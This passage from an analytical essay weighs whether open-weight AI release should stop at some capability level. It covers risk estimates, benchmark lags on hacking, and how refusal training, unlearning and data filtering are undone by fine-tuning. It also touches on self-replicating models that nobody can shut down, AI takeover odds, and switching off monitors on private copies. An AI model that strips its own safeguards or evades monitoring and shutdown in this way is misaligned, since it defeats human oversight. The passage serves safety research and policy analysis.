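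But a working attack on a browser is not a catastrophe. The network that Kimi K3 broke into had a deliberately planted way in, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Hacking is more likely to make the world vulnerable through a very large number of moderate attacks than through a single extreme one.

### Would anyone try?

Suppose that 10 million people could carry out an attack with a model's help, and that each has a one in 10 million chance of trying in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody tries that year is 0.9999999 (each person's chance of not trying) raised to the power of 10 million, or about 37%. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore about 63%.

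| People able to act | Yearly chance that each one tries | Average attempts a year | Chance of at least one attempt in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | Over 99.9% |

A more capable model raises the number in the first column, even if nobody becomes more violent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many people are able to act or how likely they are to try. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but offers no survey or count.

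Most attempts would also fail. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the case with a 63% chance of an attempt would have about a 1% chance of a successful attack each year, and nearly a 10% chance over ten years.

The main objection to premise 4 is that people who are both able and willing to kill on this scale have been very rare. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay recalled a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier asked readers for ideas for cheap and devastating terrorist attacks. Readers thought of plenty, but terrorists have carried out hardly any. This suggests that such attacks are rare because few people want to maximise deaths, and a chatbot doesn't create such people.

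Greenblatt agreed that the shortage reduces the risk substantially, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce the low probabilities in the essay, and that nobody can be confident there won't be a few. History gives some support to both sides. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. But they are only two organisations in several decades, which suggests that such groups are rare.

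The historical record may also be a poor guide to a world with very capable open models. It includes only people who had both the motive and the skill, and a model that supplies the skill would add people who have only the motive. Attempts may also not be independent. Greenblatt worries that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as has happened with mass shootings in the United States. In that case, the yearly chance in the table would jump after the first incident.

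Bostrom estimates that halving the number of dangerous people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut this kind of risk by only about 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. It could be one, a thousand or a million. Halving the number of attackers prevents a catastrophe only if the number required falls between the new total and the old one. A halving covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range on a logarithmic scale. If each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the required number, halving has about a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe when the possibilities span three such ranges, and 5% when they span six.

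Premise 4 is close to certain for hacking, since criminals and states attack computers every day. It is plausible but unproven for mass killing. The probabilities are low, and the case for taking them seriously depends on how many people an attack could kill.

### Four candidate levels

Supporters of a stopping point have proposed several abilities as the place to stop.

| Ability | What the model could do | Main danger | Does the danger require a malicious user? |
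|---|---|---|---|
| Help to novices with biological weapons | Guide people with basic training to a known agent | A pandemic | Yes |
| Autonomous exploit building | Turn software flaws into working attacks without expert help | Many attacks at once, or damage to vital services | Yes |
| Large speed-ups of AI research | Make the search for better AI methods perhaps 1.5 times as fast | More groups racing towards AI that nobody can control | No |
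| Self-replication | Obtain money and computers, and keep copies of itself running | Copies that nobody can shut down | No |

The case for a limit on open release differs between biology and hacking. A biological attack could kill millions, but few people would attempt one, so a limit for biology has to be justified by a small chance of an enormous loss. Many people would use a hacking tool, but most of the attacks would do limited damage, and defenders could use the same tool to find and fix flaws. The argument for a limit there has to rest on the total damage from many smaller attacks.

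Exploit building is easier to measure than the other three abilities, because a program either breaks into its target or doesn't. One benchmark used by UK AISI and CAISI tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. In the most serious attacks, the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. With their safeguards switched off, the most capable closed models achieved this for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. But GLM-5.3 later produced the Firefox attacks, so open-weight models had reached at least part of this level by October 2026. A rule that stopped open release at the first working exploit would therefore already have come too late, though one that stopped it at reliable attacks on well-defended networks might still have been in time.

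The argument works differently when the capability is AI research or self-replication. Someone who uses an open-weight model to speed up AI research, or who carelessly lets one run unsupervised, may have good intentions. The danger is that AI escapes human control, and ordinary competition and carelessness are enough to cause that. The argument therefore doesn't depend on an apocalyptic residual, and premise 4 becomes almost unnecessary. The evidence is also more speculative, as Seger and colleagues said of self-replication in 2023 when they listed it among the abilities that might contribute to extreme risks.

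### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimates that publishing the weights of models at the first of these levels, where they can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. This is an average over all the possible outcomes, relative to a world where developers don't publish such weights and closed models have good safeguards against this kind of misuse. In most years publication would cause no deaths. Nearly all of the expected deaths come from an increase of "somewhat more than 0.1% per year" in the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people by Greenblatt's figure.

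A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths, less than a third of Greenblatt's total of 100,000. To reach that total, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. Raising both figures would also work, for example to a 0.2% chance of 50 million deaths. Greenblatt says that the harm is "heavy-tailed", meaning that rare and extremely deadly pandemics raise the average, and that one attack could lead to more, so the total may still be what Greenblatt intended. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain and believes that it is similar to those of experts in the field. One reader thought 0.1% was too low.

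Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, so 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset this, publishing the weights would have to raise the world's output by around 0.1% to 1% beyond what the same model would achieve as a closed service, which Greenblatt doubts it would. With 30,000 deaths, the gain needed falls to 0.03% to 0.3%, which is easier to imagine, so the balance of direct costs and benefits depends on which death estimate is used.

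Greenblatt advises against campaigning to end open release at this level. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights could reduce this danger by letting researchers outside the large companies study and retrain capable models, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably outweigh even 100,000 deaths a year.

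Such small effects can decide the matter because the expected death toll is so large. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is roughly 1.6 billion expected deaths, so publication would offset a year's 100,000 deaths if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect so small, or even be sure whether publication would raise or lower the toll. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights might also increase the danger by helping more people to advance AI. If this slightly outweighed the benefit to safety research, the conclusion would reverse.

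Some readers doubted the benefit of open weights. One said that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish only small models, which reach dangerous capability levels later, and still preserve most of the research value. Greenblatt's argument also weakens if companies give outside researchers better access to closed models. It fails if governments and companies will handle the larger risks well anyway, because open weights would then have much less to improve.

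Greenblatt doesn't recommend open release either, describing it as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. Greenblatt thinks a company that did it without approval from an impartial and legitimate body would be acting aggressively. Still, Greenblatt advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against open release, partly because open models are popular and opposing them uses up political goodwill. Greenblatt would rather they press companies to keep their safety promises, test models properly and remove dangerous virology from the training data. Greenblatt guesses that removing the data might halve the risk or cut it to a third. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA might remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

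Greenblatt thinks open release will probably become bad once models make AI methods improve about 1.5 times as fast, or can replicate and adapt on their own. The same is probably true once models significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons, though Greenblatt is less certain of this. Even then, Greenblatt doesn't clearly favour campaigning against open release, because large companies and governments may not want to publish such models anyway. Greenblatt also sees little value in opposing earlier releases just to set a precedent, and might support releasing very capable models if researchers solved the problem of keeping AI under control.

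### Does the conclusion follow?

Greenblatt's position shows that someone can accept all five premises for biological weapons and still reject the conclusion, because they think open release prevents a greater harm. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the benefits of publishing a model at the dangerous level don't outweigh the damage. Defenders of open release dispute this premise too, although most of them care more about competition and concentrated power than about AI takeover.

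The premises also don't identify the level at which open release must stop. They are compatible with stopping now or ten years from now. To act on the conclusion, a developer would have to recognise the level before crossing it, and a confident forecast can be badly wrong. Bostrom recalls the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Scientists had calculated a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, assuming that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. It didn't, and the yield was 15 megatons. Failing to foresee an ability in a published model would be a mistake of the same kind. This risk favours stopping some way short of the estimated danger, but a wider margin also means withholding a larger number of useful models.

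Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, propose release conditions that become stricter as models become more capable, rather than a single cut-off. In the most sensitive fields, only verified users with an approved purpose might get the weights. This adds an option between publishing the weights and withholding them. But a verified user can still leak them, so it doesn't remove the need to decide which models are too dangerous to hand over.

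Even if there is a clear capability level at which open release should stop, the stop need not be permanent, because the defences that limit harm to an acceptable level can improve. A model that is too dangerous to publish in 2027 might be harmless in 2032 if by then laboratories screen every DNA order and software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. Seger and colleagues expected some models to become safe to release as defences improved. Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities that open and later close, and thinks it worthwhile to "buy a little time". The argument supports a permanent stop only where attackers keep their advantage however much defences improve.

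The argument against open release also applies to closed models, because their weights can be stolen. A criminal group that steals the weights gets everything that a download would have given it. Theft usually gives fewer people access than open release does, since the thief may prefer to keep the model secret, but a thief can also publish it. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has the same reason to demand strong protection for closed weights, and perhaps to oppose training some models at all.

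Other groups may later be able to build an equally capable model at much lower cost. In that case, withholding weights only delays the spread of the capability. The delay is worth having if defenders use it. But once hundreds of groups can afford to train such a model, restricting what the leading companies publish would no longer protect anyone. Safety would then depend on controlling who trains models, or on defences that work even when attackers have such models.

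## Whether safeguards can be built into the weights

Premise 3 of the argument for stopping is that once a model's weights are public, nobody can keep dangerous people from using its abilities. Since a downloaded copy comes without the developer's filters and account checks, any lasting protection has to be in the weights, which an attacker can alter. A developer can teach the model to refuse harmful requests, remove a dangerous ability after training, or try to keep the model from ever learning it.

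### Measuring a safeguard by what it costs to undo

Enough further training on enough data will undo any safeguard in published weights, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of unsolved research questions. Developers can at most hope to make removing a safeguard burdensome.

One possible standard is that a safeguard works if restoring a dangerous ability in the model costs an attacker about as much as gaining that ability without the model. Suppose a group would otherwise have to spend $1 million on experts to learn to do something dangerous. If it can restore the ability in a downloaded model for $1,000, it saves 99.9% of that cost and the safeguard has failed. If restoring the ability costs $900,000, it saves only 10%. The comparison should also include time, skill and the risk of getting caught.

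The meaning of "without the model" depends on which other models are available. If an equally capable, unprotected model is already on Hugging Face, people can get the ability with almost no effort, and even a worthless safeguard passes. This is the same moving-baseline problem as with marginal risk, so the fair comparison is with a world that has no such models. The relevant attacker is the one who can restore the ability with the fewest resources, since everyone else may be able to download the result.

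### Teaching a model to refuse

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of its training. To teach it to refuse, the developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples that pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. This changes the model's replies but does not require it to lose the knowledge behind the replies it no longer gives. Thinking Machines cites research in which refusals were concentrated in the first few words of the model's answer.

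Because the change is shallow, a little further training can reverse it, sometimes by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. In a conference talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately altered to remove their safeguards.

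Some developers release models with few built-in safeguards to remove. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful applications), and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

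Refusal training is still worth doing because it stops casual misuse and helps companies that host open models for others. But by the cost standard, it fails against anyone prepared to alter the weights.

### Removing an ability after training

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose a particular ability. The developer collects texts for the model to forget, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and others for it to retain. A common method, RMU, adjusts the weights so that the texts to forget produce noise in the model's internal calculations, while the texts to retain produce the same calculations as before. Circuit breaking, a related method, diverts the calculations triggered by harmful text so that they no longer lead to a useful answer.

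In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker by repeatedly retraining a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour. After each attempt, the developer measures how harmful the copy has become and adjusts the original weights to make the next attempt less effective.

Researchers often measure resistance in steps of further training, where each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of these defences often claimed they could resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers tested the defences, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps. The gap arises partly because a defence can hold against the attack its inventors tried but fail when someone changes the attack's settings.

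Hossain and colleagues built a common test of how well open-weight models resist tampering. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models had special defences. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth. They then rated the tampered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (full, specific and convincing help).

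All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training, did best among the defenses, lowering that score by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended. But TAR had cut the model's score on the general test from about 45% to 18% before any attack, mostly because of wrong answers and partly because of answers in the wrong format. A developer would be unlikely to release a model this damaged when an undamaged competitor was available.

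Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 training steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After some tuning, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That might protect a business from accidentally weakening its own model's safeguards, but an attacker can train for longer.

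These experiments mostly measure willingness to help, so a high score doesn't prove that the answers would have been useful to a criminal. Unlearning is supposed to remove the knowledge itself, but *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) applied three recovery methods to models that had supposedly forgotten certain facts, and recovered many of those facts without supplying any new knowledge. Questions that needed several steps of reasoning often worked better than direct ones. A model made to forget which country a scientist came from, for example, may still know the scientist's home town and which country the town is in.

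*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore pursues a stricter goal called deep unlearning, in which the model can't infer a deleted fact from anything it still knows. The developer has to find the other facts that support the deleted one and remove some of those too. For a dangerous fact in virology, the supporting facts may be ordinary biology that doctors and students need.

### Never teaching the ability

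Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text before training. The leading experiment is reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in their data and safeguards.

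The filter began with a list of terms drawn from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which lowered the share removed from that stage to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

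O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as dual-use virology. The questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version that didn't show the options together. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of common sense, reading and subjects outside biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

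The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on the scientific documents that had supplied the list of terms. The models resisted this training for its full length of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. Training on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models knowledge of biological threats. This makes sense because they had no suppressed knowledge for the extra training to uncover.

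Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences worked when the models were both trained further and given relevant text. Training the models on false biology also failed as a defence and often raised their scores.

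It is unclear how well these results carry over to bigger models. The models tested were weak even for their size and had no chatbot training. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI tested the filtering used for gpt-oss, a much larger model, and found it ineffective. They suspect that success depends on filter details that developers seldom publish. Filtering also seems to work for technical knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

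Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how model size affects data filtering. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. When they removed individual words and phrases from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

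Their retraining results are less comforting. A 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 13 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model after word-level filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document-level filtering. *Deep Ignorance*, which also used document-level filtering, reported a tenfold advantage. The two experiments differed in subject, size and measure, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but developers can't count on a tenfold advantage. Larger models also needed less retraining as a share of their original training, though that share fell more slowly with filtering than with RMU.

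### Confining an ability to a removable part

Filtering takes useful knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for those researchers, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) for getting both versions from a single training run. Its authors are mainly from the company AE Studio, with others from Anthropic.

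GRAM adds small extra modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. A layer's output is then

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ · module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ · module₂(*x*) + …

where *x* is the layer's input and each *m* is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. The developer labels the training text by subject. When the network processes virology text, the virology module is on and always learns from it, while the shared core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When it processes general text, the core always learns, and now and then a random module is switched on so that the core works well with or without it. Virology knowledge therefore collects mostly in the virology module. Before publishing the weights, the developer deletes that module.

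The main experiment used a model of 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a module had about the same effect as never training on its subject, and general performance barely fell. Any combination of modules could be deleted, so one training run yielded 16 possible versions of the model. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and removal was more thorough in larger models.

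GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With only half the text labelled, a GRAM model with its modules deleted predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. This could matter a lot, because real training data is full of mislabelled documents. The 60% figure is still far from total ignorance, but they argue that in small models most of the skill at predicting any text is general knowledge of language, which deleting a module cannot remove.

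Their retraining attack was also mild. It used about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a larger one to restore part of the ability. They didn't test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) offers some reassurance on this. It applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models like Kimi K3, moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts, and removes those experts after the assistant training. It reports that the knowledge didn't return to the rest of the network. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the underlying technique to models of up to 32 billion parameters, but targets bad behaviour learned in training rather than dangerous knowledge.

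In July 2026 Anthropic, which considers guardrails on open weights very difficult, mentioned the modular work as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. The method offers about the same protection for the public copy as good filtering does. Its main attraction is commercial, because a developer can publish the reduced model and sell vetted laboratories access to the full one. That gives companies a reason to withhold the dangerous part, as long as nobody leaks or steals it.

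### Biology and hacking

The computer time needed to attack a filtered model is cheap. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attack that needed ten times as many steps would still be cheap, so the number of steps a model withstands is a poor measure of safety by itself.

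Data may be the larger cost. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and suggest that an attacker could need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to get good material for retraining. They acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort put into such a collection relates to its effect. Much of what a filter removes is published science, which other people can also collect. But the filtered models resisted retraining on a large collection of that kind, so cheap data may not be enough.

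In biology, these costs are higher for novices than for experts. Much dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which conditions made a procedure work, and Thinking Machines argues that models learn these more from particular documents than from general reasoning. A novice doesn't know which findings are missing or whether a retrained model's answers are right. An expert could judge both, but has less need of the model. Filtering could therefore come close to meeting the cost standard for novices working alone, the people most biological capability thresholds are about, unless a skilled group publishes a restored version of the model.

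The failure with supplied text is a bigger worry because models now routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker could find easily available answers without a model. That is fair for a simple fact, but less convincing for a long project in which the model reads hundreds of papers, compares them and explains why an experiment went wrong. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a filtered model might also search badly. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

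Hacking skills are much harder to separate from useful ones. To fix a flaw in a program, a model has to recognise it and understand what it allows, which is also most of what an attacker needs. A filter could remove descriptions of known attacks, but a model that reads and writes code well could often work out an attack from the program itself. Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module doesn't show whether the skills can be separated, because it learned from research papers while the core went on learning from ordinary code. They also measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into anything.

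Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. Developers are working to fix for all users the general faults that limited gpt-oss in OpenAI's hacking tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro remained strong at hacking even after Moonshot tried to weaken it. An attacker can also check automatically whether a break-in worked, so retraining a model for hacking may need less expert-written data than retraining one for biology. For now, premise 3 looks close to true for hacking. It is probably even closer to true for speeding up AI research, which relies on the programming and mathematical skills that developers most want their models to have.

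### Could a strong model work out what was removed?

Even in biology, filtering may only delay a model that reasons well enough. Scientists discovered the dangerous facts by reasoning from other facts and doing experiments. A model that knows the rest of biology, chemistry and medicine might reconstruct what its developer left out, and each improvement in general reasoning would make this easier. If so, filtering would fail for the most capable models, where it matters most.

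*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives the objection some experimental support. It tested whether a model could infer censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training data. In one of five tasks, researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then name the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no single document contained enough information to identify it. However, the inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. Also, a city's location can be calculated from distances, but reasoning alone may not reveal the result of a laboratory experiment that nobody has described to the model.

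Multi-step questions can recover facts from models that were trained to forget them, but this is weaker evidence against filtering training data than it seems. Those models had once learned the facts, and traces may have remained in the weights. A model trained on filtered data has no such traces unless the filter missed some of the forbidden text.

However, two studies, one by Rathi and Radford and one by Roland and colleagues, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. If larger models could easily fill in what they had missed, the gap should have narrowed. But the models tested had at most 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 560 times as many, and none could reason at length the way current leading models do. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few missed documents or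 from examples it finds with a search tool.

They add that a model forced to reason its way to a forbidden answer would write a lot of text that a monitor could flag. A monitor helps a company serving the model to customers, but someone running a private copy can switch it off.

The decisive experiment would be to train a model of the leading size on filtered data, give it search tools and plenty of time to reason, and compare how much it helps novices with how much an otherwise identical unfiltered model does. This would be expensive, and the unfiltered model would be dangerous to publish. A developer who wants to rely on filtering for a highly capable release would need a test close to this, including worst-case fine-tuning of the finished model, because results from small models can't show whether the missing knowledge will stay missing.

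## The delay between closed and open models, and what defenders can do with it

Premise 5 of the argument for stopping is that defences won't keep the harm to an acceptable level. If developers can't keep a dangerous ability out of published weights, other people have to make it less harmful, for example by fixing software or screening orders for DNA. So far these defenders have usually had some warning, because the most capable models have been closed and open-weight models have matched them only months later. Open release might therefore be safe if defenders are ready for each dangerous ability by the time anyone can download it.

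### How much time defenders need

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why there is a delay and why it ends. Better algorithms and chips lower the cost of training a model to a given standard. The companies that spend the most use the savings to go beyond that standard, so they usually reach a new capability first. The same savings later allow groups with less money to train models with that capability. Pilz and colleagues wanted the leading companies to check their models for emerging risks and share what they learned, and governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available.

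*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". It responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards. Toner agrees that some people will attempt attacks, but objects that the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more companies develop it, and that such limits block good uses along with bad ones.

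Defenders are ready in time if

adaptation time ≤ lag − access delay

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. The access delay is the time between the closed model reaching the capability and defenders getting to use it. Adaptation time is how long society needs to build defences against the capability.

Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one after six months, and software companies get the closed model after one month. They then have five months to find the flaws it can exploit, fix them and get the fixes onto people's machines. If this takes four months, they finish a month before the open model arrives. If it takes eight, attackers can use the open model for three months while many of the flaws are still there.

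In practice, defenders finish at different times. A browser company can update most of its users fairly quickly, while a small hospital may run old software for years. The condition can therefore hold for one group and fail for another, and the safety of a release depends on how much harm attackers can do through the slowest group.

Some preparation can start before the closed model exists. Toner counts the buffer from when people can clearly forecast a capability, and thought in 2025 that this point had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens. An early start matters most in biology, because much of the preparation takes years. Toner's examples include vaccine development, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring.

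Toner would lengthen the buffer with better forecasts and limited delays to open release, but warns that it may still be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner limits the argument to misuse by people, and is less hopeful that society could adapt in the same way to AI that escapes human control.

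### Measurements of the lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open and closed models on 70 hacking tasks, including finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking codes. The easiest 18 suit people with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest eight typically need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

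GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", its simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months.

AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even at its release.

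The open models were also cheaper to use. At list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, they cost $12.50 and 28 cents per task, respectively. An attacker who waits for an open model can therefore afford many more attempts, although AISI ran the open models through other providers and real costs may differ.

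AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their full ability. It gave less weight to the simulated networks than to the 70 tasks because it had fewer of them, and because a model can get stuck in a network through poor planning as well as poor hacking. It also warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The measurement covers only hacking, so the lag in biology may be different.

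American tests also found a lag of four months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined results from several hacking benchmarks into one score, which put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 was far behind the newest closed models at building exploits, which are working attacks on a software flaw. This was measured with ExploitBench, the set of 41 known Chrome flaws also used in the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3. A model is given a vulnerable version of Chrome and the fix, and earns points for each step towards complete control. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

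When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. They didn't estimate in months how far Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed models, and their overall hacking score for it was less certain than for other models because the score came from this one benchmark.

Estimates for later models vary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, put GLM-5.3 around four months behind, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag for the same model, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which implies a lag of four to five months, from June to the publication of the weights on 4 November.

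| Source | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, combined score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, as reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Leading American systems | About 4 |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier | 6–7 |
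| AISI, three simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4–5 |

Open models can catch up on a particular skill faster than any of these averages suggest. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test with ten break-in scenarios, including one based on a flaw that let attackers take over accounts at a major American bank. The open GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, the closed model it was allegedly distilled from. Defenders who planned around an average delay would have prepared too late for the skills in that test.

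### Project Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3

Events in 2026 tested defenders' head start in practice. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and began Project Glasswing, which gave trusted organisations early access to the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join these into a complete one.

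CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* describes the group as elite and limited, and lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among its members. These companies got access with almost no delay, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software had to wait for a member to report a flaw. Anthropic could have shortened that wait by admitting more members, but each one would have increased the chance of misuse or a leak.

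On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime. The Interconnects catalogue dates the release of the weights to 4 September, three weeks after the announcement.

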